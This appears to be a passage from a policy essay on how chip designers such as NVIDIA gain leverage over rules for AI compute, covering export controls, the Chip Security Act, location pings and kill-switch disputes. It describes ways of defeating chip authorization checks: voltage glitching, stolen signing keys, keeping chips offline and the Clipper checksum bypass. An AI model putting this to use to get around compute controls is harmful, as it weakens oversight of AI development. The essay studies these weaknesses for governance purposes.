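The even split is an assumption, and a firm that captured only a quarter of the total gain would get a concession of 45 instead of 150. The 270 for chips already sold is probably too high, because those chips make up a smaller share of the world's compute every year, so the harm from leaving them unchecked should shrink too. Nobody has measured *B* for a real scheme, and people who think unauthorized training runs could be catastrophic would set it far higher than people who don't. The formula is more useful for seeing which changes matter than for predicting an outcome.

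A publisher facing hold-up by a press owner can give in by paying more money, but a regulator usually can't pay a firm extra to obey the law. A firm with leverage would therefore have to seek concessions in the rules, such as later deadlines, exemptions or favorable technical standards, which are hard to distinguish from sensible policy.

### Why sales bans end early

The length of the ban depends on politics, and political scientists have long argued that governments find it hard to punish large firms because doing so also hurts the government. The best-known version of this argument is Charles Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison". *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarizes its claim that many reforms automatically trigger a penalty of unemployment or a sluggish economy. A government that doubled the minimum wage overnight would face this penalty even if no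 business leader lobbied against the change. Political scientists call the influence this gives firms the structural power of business.

A sales ban on NVIDIA would set off the same mechanism. American AI developers would run short of chips, and investors and suppliers would lose money, so voters and ministers would have reasons to end the ban even if NVIDIA had no lobbyists. The model can include these losses. If the government's side loses 20 units and the firm loses 30 for every month of the ban, an extra month lowers the concession by only 5. If both sides lose the same amount, extending the ban doesn't lower the concession.

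In 2025, a US restriction on NVIDIA's chip sales to China lasted about three months. In April the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export the H20, a less powerful chip that NVIDIA had designed for China to comply with earlier US rules. The company expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). President Trump let the sales resume in July, days after meeting Jensen Huang at the White House.

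Mint attributes the reversal mostly to Huang's personal lobbying, which included a promise to invest as much as $500 billion in the United States. He also argued that the restriction would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, but that concern would have existed without him, since other officials, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, shared it. Beijing also had something to offer, and after the reversal it allowed a $35 billion deal involving American chip-software makers that it had held up for about a year. A government has to resist all of these pressures to keep a ban in place.

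The H20 case is weak evidence of hold-up, because the government was not waiting for NVIDIA to build anything, but it is good evidence that a restriction with powerful opponents could realistically last three months.

### What a government can do to a chip company

Culpepper (2017), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, observes that earlier scholars of structural power stressed the state's dependence on the owners of capital but struggled to explain why business often loses. Lindblom himself saw dependence in both directions. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books drew from his *Politics and Markets* the rule that no market exists except under the protection of political authority.

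Chip companies need that protection more than most. A furniture maker can sell abroad without permission, but NVIDIA needs a license for each restricted chip it sells to China, and the government can refuse the license, change its terms or investigate past sales. The government used this position to hold up NVIDIA over the H20, as the publisher did to the printer in the printing example. NVIDIA had made the chip for one market under one set of rules. After the rules changed, its stock of H20s was worth far less, and the size of the charge suggests that it expected to earn little by selling them elsewhere. When the H20's return to the Chinese market was almost agreed, Trump asked for 20% of the revenue from sales to China in exchange for the licenses, and the two sides settled on 15%.

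Governments can also threaten executives with prosecution, not just their firms with lost sales. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang at a December 3, 2026 hearing that he should face prosecution if he had committed crimes. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled NVIDIA chips into China. A criminal inquiry doesn't end after two months because customers are short of chips, and executives may fear it more than a bad quarter. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said he did not care how indispensable Huang or others thought Huang was (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

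NVIDIA had made concessions three days before. It required Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States, said it would apply the new remote-access rule worldwide, and supported a law to give the rule a firmer legal basis. It also expressed confidence in Congress to decide, with the administration, which chips may go to countries of concern and in what quantities. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's description of these steps as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is "to comply fully".

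This is serious evidence against the claim that dependence gives the firms power over the rules. NVIDIA changed its position within weeks, and some of what it offered was work that only it could do. But the concessions were easier to make than they might have been, because Fleet Intelligence already existed and NVIDIA chose the terms on which it became compulsory. The company also did not offer the part of compute authorization that it has resisted most. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The November announcement did not withdraw that position. Congress does not yet know whether the pressure that got NVIDIA to report on its chips would also get it to build a check that stops them.

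It is also unclear how long the pressure will last. On the day of the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that Congress should end the inquiry if it found nothing and let Huang concentrate on growing NVIDIA, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). But Cyprus Mail reports that Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027, and that Gregory Meeks, who says NVIDIA had no one really in charge of export compliance, is in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee. If Congress keeps up the pressure for a year or two, the firm's loss in the model grows and its leverage could disappear.

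### A body without a state behind it

All of these powers belong to the US government. An international authorizing body would have no export licenses to refuse and no prosecutors, so it would have to rely on Washington to use these powers on its behalf. In the invented example, a body with no ban behind it concedes 180 instead of 150. The difference is small because the ban was so short. If the government were willing to keep up a ban for a year, it would concede nothing, while the body would still concede 180.

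A dispute over email at the International Criminal Court suggests how such reliance can go wrong. The court, which tries people for war crimes, uses Microsoft software. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

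Microsoft disputes the broader claim that it cut off the court. It said in June 2025 that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had stayed in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Its statement doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. In both accounts, an official of an international institution lost an American company's service after the American government sanctioned him.

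Washington therefore did have power over the firm, but used it against the international body. The same could happen to a compute authority if, for example, it refused to authorize an American military project. The firm implementing its decisions would then have to choose between the authority's instructions and those of the government that licenses its exports. NVIDIA has already told the Senate that it follows U.S. government policy.

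The comparison has limits. The United States never joined the court and has opposed it under several presidents, but it would presumably help found a compute authority. Email is also easier to replace than firmware. Khan changed providers, and the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package. A body that lost NVIDIA's cooperation could not move its chips to another firmware signer.

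An international body might have more power than Washington does if its members acted together. Farrell and Newman (2015) argue in *Structuring Power* that regulators can change a firm's exit options by extending their own jurisdiction or by reshaping the rules of other jurisdictions. The United States extended its jurisdiction when it applied its leasing rule to data centers in third countries. China also has leverage over NVIDIA, since its officials opened an inquiry into one of the company's completed deals and then froze it when the H20 returned. If the United States, China and Europe all agreed to close their markets to a designer that missed a deadline, the designer would have no comparable market left. But the body would need all three to agree in every dispute.

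### Firms with different interests

Chip makers and cloud operators often want different things. The GAIN AI Act, a bill that members of Congress tried to attach to the annual defense bill in late 2025, would have made chip makers offer their advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because it would have let them buy chips ahead of Chinese rivals. NVIDIA opposed it as unnecessary, saying the company would not deprive American customers of chips. The White House also lobbied against it, and lawmakers left it out of the defense bill, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

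A year later, in its November 2026 announcement, NVIDIA said it had "always supported first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries. This is consistent with its earlier position if the company favors the practice and objected only to being required to follow it. Still, its change of tone suggests that opposition to a particular bill can soften quickly when the politics change.

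The dispute over the GAIN AI Act fits Culpepper's expectation that researchers will focus more on individual states and large firms as political actors, and less on how capitalism favors all businesses alike. The dispute is also useful to an authorizing body, because cloud companies that own their chips might back a rule that NVIDIA dislikes, as long as it also binds their competitors. They could testify that a deadline is realistic, or offer to test an update on their own machines.

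Their support would not shorten the replacement time, because neither Microsoft nor the body can sign NVIDIA's firmware. Having several firms can weaken the body's bargaining position when they do different jobs or cover different chips. NVIDIA and Google would each have a veto over a 90% cut like Buterin's, because each designs more than a tenth of the world's compute.

In the model, a second firm with a veto raises the total concession the body must make. Suppose that two firms are each indispensable, that each would lose 60 by refusing, and that the body still loses 360 if either refuses. An equal split of the gains from agreement among the three gives each firm a concession of 100. Each gets less than the 150 that a single firm got, but together they get 200. By contrast, the body gains when firms that can do the same job compete.

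### Whether other theories already cover this

Accounts of capture leave out this kind of leverage, but other scholarship addresses it. Hold-up and structural power both describe influence that works without persuading any official, and two more recent lines of work come closer to describing this leverage.

In 2017 Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal set out a theory of regulatory intermediaries, organizations such as auditors and certifiers that stand between a regulator and the people it regulates. Regulators use them because they have skills or staff that the regulator lacks, and the theory allows for intermediaries that pursue their own interests or come under the influence of the firms they check. NVIDIA would be an intermediary when it attests that a customer's chips comply, and it would also be a regulated firm because the rules would restrict what it may sell. The theory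 has terms for both roles. However, an auditor's client can usually hire another auditor, while finding a replacement for NVIDIA would take unusually long.

Benjamin Braun's 2020 account of infrastructural power is the closest parallel. Braun studied the European Central Bank, which carries out monetary policy by trading in private financial markets and so needs those markets to work well. He traced how the bank helped fend off a tax on repo, the market for short-term secured loans, and helped revive the market for bundled loans. The bank had its own reasons for wanting these results, and the financial industry benefited. An authorizing body that accepted a December deadline because it needed a working check would be acting in much the same way.

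Braun's case makes the general claim more believable, since the European Central Bank has many expert staff and strong legal independence. It also shows that the claim is not new. The chip case adds dependence on single firms. The European Central Bank relied on markets with many participants, none of which could shut those markets down, while a body that authorized chips would rely on a few companies that each hold a key no one else has. The defensible claim is therefore narrower, that the usual remedies for capture don't address this power.

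### Removing lobbying, jobs and access

NVIDIA also has plenty of ordinary influence, so evidence of concessions proves little unless that influence can be told apart from hold-up or structural power. Fairfield (2015), in *Structural power in comparative political economy*, recommends assessing structural power alongside instrumental power, which firms exercise through deliberate political action such as lobbying. To separate these kinds of influence, one can ask whether a change in a rule, a date or an exemption would still have happened without the firm's lobbyists, job offers to officials and private meetings. If so, hold-up or structural power may explain it.

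CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that NVIDIA's lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, while its number of lobbyists rose from 4 to 34. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose board includes NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent $1.8 million in 2025. A former official of the association told CBS News that it had come to echo NVIDIA. These totals exclude other spending that buys goodwill, such as the $25 million that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he had given toward a new White House ballroom, according to The Korea Times. That is about five times what NVIDIA spent on lobbying in 2025.

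Access to officials also adds to a firm's bargaining power. Two people told CBS News that Teter at times called the Commerce Secretary and the head of BIS several times a day. An anonymous former department official said that the agency had come to put the company's success ahead of national security, which would be regulatory capture if true. NVIDIA describes Teter's dealings as a respectful back-and-forth.

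The defeat of the GAIN AI Act fails the test. NVIDIA didn't threaten to withhold anything the government needed, and the bill might well have passed without NVIDIA's lobbying and the White House's help. An episode from the sales of the H200, a stronger chip that the administration allowed into China on conditions, also fails. According to a congressional committee's summary of Teter's testimony, reported by Cyprus Mail, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with NVIDIA, NVIDIA collected edits from Chinese buyers, and Teter joined a call to explain those buyers' position to US agencies. The department chose to use NVIDIA as a go-between when it could have published a draft and asked for comments.

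The H20 reversal depended partly on access to Trump. Without the dinner, the meetings and the promised investment, he would still have heard that Huawei would gain, but he might not have acted on it in July. The hypothetical delay from March to December would be just as possible under a ban on meetings, because the ban would not change who holds the signing key.

The test relies on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, so it needs evidence that could support either dependence or capture. A concession suggests dependence if the firm has few lobbyists, or if the regulator checked the firm's excuse and found it true. It suggests capture if it came straight after a private meeting, on a point where the regulator had other ways to get the work done. Information is the hardest channel to classify, because a regulator can hire engineers instead of relying on the firm for general facts,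 but some facts about a chip are known only to the company that designed it.

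## Writing technical rules when the firms hold the knowledge

Firms can influence a rule while it is still being written. Officials who set technical requirements for a chip need to know what the chip can do. Its designer knows the most about that, but the designer's costs and sales depend on what it tells them.

### From a question about feasibility to a rule

Suppose an authorizing body wants every accelerator to show once a day that it is still in its licensed country. The body's staff need to know whether existing chips can do this, whether the check would help hackers, and what it would cost. NVIDIA's engineers can consult design files, failure records and test machines, but the staff have only the product manual. NVIDIA can influence the rule without lying by focusing on the hardest version of the check, truthfully explaining why it is risky, and mentioning that a milder version is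 half finished. Officials who can't test these claims before their deadline will probably write a rule that the milder version satisfies, because it is the only version they know will exist.

Officials can discount what the firm tells them, but then they learn little from it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance a check can't be built. A firm that dislikes the check will call it infeasible whenever it is, and, say, 80% of the time when it isn't. After hearing "infeasible", the official should raise the estimate only to about 35% (0.30 divided by 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.80). If the firm admits the check is feasible, the official learns much more, because a firm that opposes a rule has little reason to admit that falsely. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning helps with real disputes about feasibility.

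In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, spoke of "software or physical changes" that could make chips easier to locate (Taipei Times, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that the government intended to work with the industry on this. The main bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, provides for locating exported AI chips but, unlike compute authorization, not for disabling them.

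### The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

Bill Foster had also wanted to keep unlicensed chips from booting, but the bill he and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in the House in May 2025 required only tracking. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days after enactment to require location verification. The department would only have had to study ways to disable smuggled chips or change how they function.

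A later draft substitute of July 15, 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed the 180 days to one year and appears to have dropped the study of ways to change smuggled chips. Under the draft, inspectors could visit the buyer's site and count the chips, a US company could certify that it still controlled them, or a chip could answer timed messages from a trusted server. The Secretary of Commerce could also accept other methods that established location with significant confidence.

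The timed messages, called pings, rely on the speed of signals in optical fiber, which is about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds, round trip, can't be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't seem nearer than it is. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fiber. A 10-millisecond reply would therefore rule out Shenzhen, provided that it came from the chip itself and not from someone with a copy of the chip's key.

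Under a clause in the July draft, the bill may not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would limit a chip to a set area. The clause also covers hardware-based location checks, so the bill would not direct the department to demand new circuits. The clause does not prohibit any of these requirements, and the department would keep whatever powers it has under other laws. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by an AI safety advocacy group, overstates the clause by calling it a ban.

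The firms' answers also carry legal weight because the department would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The easiest proof that a technique is feasible on a given date is a product that someone already ships. A designer that has a location tool on that date, or has chosen not to finish one, therefore helps to decide what the law demands. Congress had a sensible reason for this wording, since it keeps the department from ordering something that nobody can build.

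The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee kept the one-year deadline and the phrase about feasibility, and added that verification should be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines, but admits to having no legal expertise. The association's public letter against the bill appeared eight months after the July draft, so it can't have caused the change, though earlier lobbying could have. Rehman's stronger point is that the bill describes inspections only as "periodic", and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back into place for the day.

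The Chip Security Act advanced again after a scandal and an election. In November 2026 Huang admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy, a claim Beijing rejects. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. By November 11 the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to approve including it in the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who say the text changed little. The act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. As of December 4, Congress still had to pass the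 package, as it has done with a defense bill every year for half a century.

### Who said that tracking was feasible, and when

While the bill was moving through Congress, the industry's public doubts did not match the private statements that others attribute to NVIDIA. The most detailed outside assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. The researchers judged location methods by whether others can verify the result, how accurate and secure it is, and whether an inspector can repeat it. Pings and physical inspections did best. Pings cost less and scale better, so the researchers recommend a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

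| Date | Who | Position on tracking | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Foster | The technology is available, much of it in NVIDIA's chips | Interview with Reuters, whose outside experts agreed |
| 2025, reportedly | NVIDIA, to congressional staff | Software checks are "technically feasible to develop" | Quotation in CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill |
| December 2025 | NVIDIA | It had built location software and shown it privately | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters; a company official explained the method |
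| March 2026 | Semiconductor Industry Association | "New, untested, and potentially infeasible" | The association's public letter |
| September 2026 | CSET | Possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" | Published study |
| November 12, 2026 | Foster, about NVIDIA | Its representatives said they could do it | His word alone; nothing in writing |
| November 30, 2026 | NVIDIA | Its tool will be compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States | Company announcement |

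According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that the NVIDIA representatives' reaction during technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". If he remembers correctly, they made an admission against NVIDIA's interest, and it should greatly raise an official's estimate of what the company can do. But Foster cosponsors the bill and has his own reasons to tell the story, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

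The positions in the table conflict less if "feasible" means different things in different rows. Estimating one chip's location in a laboratory is feasible in a weaker sense than running a service that covers data centers worldwide and resists attempts to cheat it. In March 2026 the association could fairly call tracking untested at scale, because NVIDIA did not release its tool generally until May. The association also speaks for other chip companies, some of which may have had no such tool. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because a prominent member had been demonstrating the software for months.

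CAIS Action Fund points out that trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any requirement took effect. Validation at that scale requires deployment, so the firms could have postponed the rule by not deploying the technology. The Fund says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Outsiders could therefore test at least the basic claim without waiting for NVIDIA.

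The doubters still had reasonable objections to location checks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles for the best accuracy of pings, while CAIS Action Fund gives about 50. Either is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shenzhen, but not to identify the warehouse a chip is in. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that it never answers a ping. CSET says that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention, and that they are mainly useful for producing leads and raising smugglers' costs.

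The firms were also a main source of information on the scale of smuggling. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that NVIDIA's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and that customers monitor themselves, Fortune reported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power. In October 2026 NVIDIA was still calling the known diversion insignificant beside China's existing capacity, according to Infobae. On December 1 Huang accepted under oath that some chips had ended up in China, according to Gregory Meeks's *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times. Huang maintains that NVIDIA never knowingly sold to a customer it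 expected to divert chips. He may have believed his 2025 claim, but a rule-making body that relied on it would have seen no need for a rule.

Trade groups also object that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and give Chinese competitors a larger share of the world market, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. CAIS Action Fund replies that tracking would let Washington approve larger sales to trusted countries, and the July draft mentions faster licensing for chips with better security. Neither side can point to a market where tracking has been compulsory long enough to measure its effect on sales.

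### NVIDIA's argument against kill switches

At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over its H20 chip. According to Fortune (2025), they cited unnamed American experts in saying that the company had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely, and they pointed to calls in Congress for tracking. NVIDIA answered within days with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware noted. The company denied that its chips contain any such controls and argued that they never should.

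NVIDIA GPUs run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centers. If they all contained a remote off switch, an attacker who gained control of it could do enormous damage at once. Security engineers normally layer defenses so that no single failure is fatal, but a hardwired switch would create a single point of failure that the owner could not remove. NVIDIA also points out that when researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, governments and companies cooperated to fix them, whereas a law requiring a kill switch would make companies create a vulnerability on purpose. Customers abroad would have good reason to distrust American chips, and China's summons of NVIDIA suggests that this distrust can arise even before Congress passes such a law.

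NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had a secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, so that police with legal authority could join the halves and listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way for users to avoid this surveillance. The chip sent a block of data with each call that investigators needed to find the right key, but the receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 tries on average, and then hold an encrypted call that the police could not open. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government abandoned the program.

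The Clipper comparison is a weak argument against pings, because Clipper gave the government access to the contents of private calls, while a ping reveals roughly where a chip is. CAIS Action Fund adds that a location check can run as a software update over channels NVIDIA already uses for attestation, without reading a customer's data or affecting the chip's work. In its post, NVIDIA distinguishes optional software under the user's control from hardware backdoors. It therefore leaves room for location software but objects to making a location check compulsory or building it into the chip. By November 2026, NVIDIA had made a location check compulsory for some customers.

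In response to privacy concerns, CAIS Action Fund says that location data would stay with the companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion. This limits government surveillance but lets each firm decide what counts as credible, and in 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, was saying that there was no evidence of diversion.

NVIDIA's argument is much stronger against an off-switch, which compute authorization would need. Every accelerator under Buterin's scheme would depend on a weekly message, so criminals and hostile states would have a reason to attack the delivery system. Storing several approvals on each chip would give operators time to recover but would slow an emergency stop. Thieves who stole the regulator's signing key could run chips without permission, but they couldn't stop anyone else's chips with the key alone. NVIDIA's own firmware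 key is already a single point of failure, because someone who stole it could sign code that disables chips and try to get owners to install it. An authorization scheme would add to this danger, and outsiders can't judge by how much without access to the firmware.

NVIDIA doesn't mention that Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control while still using the encryption, much as an owner might fool a license check and keep computing. Blaze found the flaw as an outsider with a device to test, which is an argument for letting outsiders test enforcement chips before a rule depends on them.

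### When Apple and Google set the terms

Governments faced a similar dependence in 2020, when they wanted phone apps to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. That April, Apple and Google announced a joint system called exposure notification. Phones using it exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, and an infected user could upload the codes their phone had sent. Other phones downloaded the list and checked for matches, so no central server recorded who had met whom. Britain, France and Germany had planned apps that would send records of users' encounters to a central server, where health officials could use them to study how the virus spread.

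Centralized contact-tracing apps ran into Apple's limit on what an app can broadcast over Bluetooth while an iPhone is locked. No government could lift that limit. Apple and Google provided a way around it only for apps that used their design and met their conditions, including that the app come from a public health authority and collect no location data from the phone.

Germany changed to the firms' design in late April. Britain tested its own app on the Isle of Wight in May and dropped it in June, after officials reported that it detected 4% of iPhones and 75% of Android phones. France asked Apple to relax the limit, and when Apple refused, it launched a central design anyway. The French app warned 14 people in its first three weeks. Apple and Google kept enforcing their conditions after launch. In April 2021 they blocked an update to the app for England and Wales because it would have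 asked infected users to share the places they had checked into.

There were also serious public arguments for the firms' design. Hundreds of academics signed a letter in April 2020 warning against central databases of contacts, so German ministers may have changed their minds on the merits. Britain is better evidence of dependence on the firms, because its officials kept their own design until the phone tests failed, and even then complained that the firms' system measured distance poorly. France shows that a government could refuse the firms' design, but its app hardly worked as a result.

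Apple and Google controlled what the apps could do, much as NVIDIA uses its signing key to control what its chips load. But Washington has more leverage over NVIDIA than the three governments had over Apple and Google. The apps were voluntary public services, and the governments had only weeks to act. Washington can deny NVIDIA export licenses, and it has had since 2025 to settle the rules for tracking. An authorizing body that tried to add a new check during an AI emergency would be in a position closer to Britain's.

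### Which changes would have happened without lobbying

The test from the previous section is whether a change would still have happened without the firm's lobbyists, jobs for officials and private meetings. Exposure notification mostly passes, because the iPhone would have blocked the British app even if Apple had no lobbyists in London.

The delay in passing the Chip Security Act is mostly not an example of firms' technical knowledge holding up rules. By May 2025 experts outside the industry were already telling Reuters that the technology was available, so Congress could have consulted them. NVIDIA also had a large lobbying operation, and in December 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Republican senators in a closed meeting that excluded Democrats, as Fortune (2025) reported. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective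 source on sales to China. Hindustan Times attributes the failure of earlier restrictions partly to the White House's alliance with NVIDIA and other technology companies. Lobbying can't explain all of the delay, since most bills in Congress stall even without industry opposition. But the bill revived because of a scandal and an election, and no new discovery about chips played an obvious part.

Congress might have preferred software even without lobbyists, since nobody can add circuits to chips that are already in data centers and new designs take years. That part of the bill could reflect real dependence on the firms. The apparent deletion of the study on disabling smuggled chips is harder to explain this way, because the department could have commissioned the study without the firms building anything. Lawmakers may have worried about losing foreign sales, or someone may have persuaded them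 in private. The clause on kill switches can't be a response to NVIDIA's August post, because the July draft already contained it.

NVIDIA's announcement of November 30, 2026 is harder to classify. The company acted under heavy pressure from Congress, which suggests that the government had the upper hand. But it acted days before the final text was due, with a product it already owned, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* noted that the move could ease some lawmakers' concerns. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA also promised physical inspections after delivery. If the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department will have a year to write its requirement, and NVIDIA's tool will already be in use as an example of what is feasible.

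### Getting answers the firm doesn't control

An authorizing body can build a prototype before it asks the firms what is possible. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept of his license would take three months, and the H100 demonstrations suggest that small teams can build location checks. Once a working example exists, a firm that objects has to explain why it can't be extended, which is a narrower claim than that the idea is infeasible. Prototypes help less with off-switches. Outsiders can use the functions that NVIDIA's software exposes, but they can't run their own firmware on a chip without NVIDIA's signature, so a convincing test of a license check needs NVIDIA's cooperation from the start.

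Independent laboratories could test what can't be tested with a prototype. The body would require the designer to provide sample chips, firmware source code and failure records in confidence, and the laboratory would report to the body. The United States and Canada already use accredited laboratories to test the encryption products that their governments buy. There, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. A body that depended on the results would do better to choose and pay the laboratory itself.

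A duty to disclose would deal with the gap between private and public statements. Each designer would answer questions about feasibility in writing, list its prototypes and internal tests, correct its answers when it learned more, and face penalties for false ones. A trade association could still write letters, but its members would have to state their own positions. Huang's testimony suggests that the setting matters, since he conceded under oath in 2026 something he had flatly denied to reporters in 2025. The body would have to keep some answers secret, because a detailed account of how to cheat the check would help people do it.

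CSET recommends that BIS begin with a flexible rule that lets each company choose its own method, then decide after a testing period whether to mandate one. This would produce evidence from several designs at once. But it would also let the firms decide what gets built while BIS is forming its view, so BIS would need its own prototype in the trial. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers that send the pings and collect the reports. NVIDIA, however, designed its software to use NVIDIA's own servers.

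### Signs that officials wrote a rule around a product

A future location rule probably describes an existing product if it accepts reports only through the chip designer's own service or gives the regulator no way to send a ping itself. The list of covered chips could be another sign. NVIDIA's integrity check doesn't cover the H100, so a rule that required signed evidence only from newer chips, without a risk-based reason, would match the tool's limits.

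The accuracy standard in a location rule can show whether officials started from the problem or from what firms' software could already do. A rule might require a chip's location only to the country level because the problem is smuggling across borders, or because the available software can't report anything more precise. Officials who started from the problem could explain what happens near a border and what an owner must do when a chip stops responding. They would also have set the passing score before seeing any firm's results.

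The Chip Security Act does fairly well by these measures. The July draft accepts several methods, and another designer could satisfy it with its own tool or with inspectors. Its weak point is the phrase that ties feasibility to the date of enactment. Under it, a firm that improves its product a year later has no duty to offer the improvement. The July draft partly corrects this by requiring the department to assess new mechanisms every year for several years. Those assessments would help most if the department could test the mechanisms itself instead of learning about them from the firms' announcements.

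## Setting start dates and keeping the mechanism updated

Whatever start date officials choose, a rule that relies on a company's product can't restrain anyone until the product exists and enough machines contain it. For accelerators, that depends on the designer's schedule and on how many older chips are still running. The authorizing body would also need the designer's help after the start date, because outsiders find flaws in firmware and signing keys expire.

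### New circuits or new firmware

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware guarantees, estimate that designers would need one to four years to add a new circuit to all the leading accelerators. They call the estimate rough because NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules, and some of their sources estimate that a major change takes three years from design to rollout. They cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI development. The full replacement would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design work. Petrie and Aarne wanted the hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build before 2030. In April 2026, Ansari still rated the hardware as lacking a working prototype.

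NVIDIA has released a new generation of data-center chips about every two years, most recently Rubin in 2026. If a circuit change takes three years, one that the body specifies at the end of 2026 would miss a generation launched in 2028. NVIDIA would have to fit it into a mid-life revision or hold it until about 2030. Specifying a change a few months late can therefore delay it by much longer, if engineers have already stopped changing the design.

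Chip makers can keep selling an old generation after they launch a new one. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2022, when H100 sales began, NVIDIA sold about 6,000 H100s and 215,000 of the older A100s. It was still selling A100s five quarters later. If a body required the mechanism only in new designs, chips without it would stay on sale until the older products were discontinued. If it required the mechanism in every chip sold after a certain date, NVIDIA would have to update the older product or withdraw it.

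Firmware is much quicker, about a year by Petrie's earlier estimate, but it relies on whatever protection the chip already has. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack called voltage glitching, in which someone loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the signature. If the chip has no defenses against this, the check can wrongly pass. The attack requires physical access, so a large cloud company would find it hard to do this to thousands of GPUs unnoticed. A government with its own data centers and guards would find it easier.

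The body could use firmware first and new circuits later, which would give it a weak check soon and a strong one eventually. But it would then need NVIDIA to finish both, and NVIDIA could argue that work on the firmware had delayed the circuits.

### How long the old chips matter

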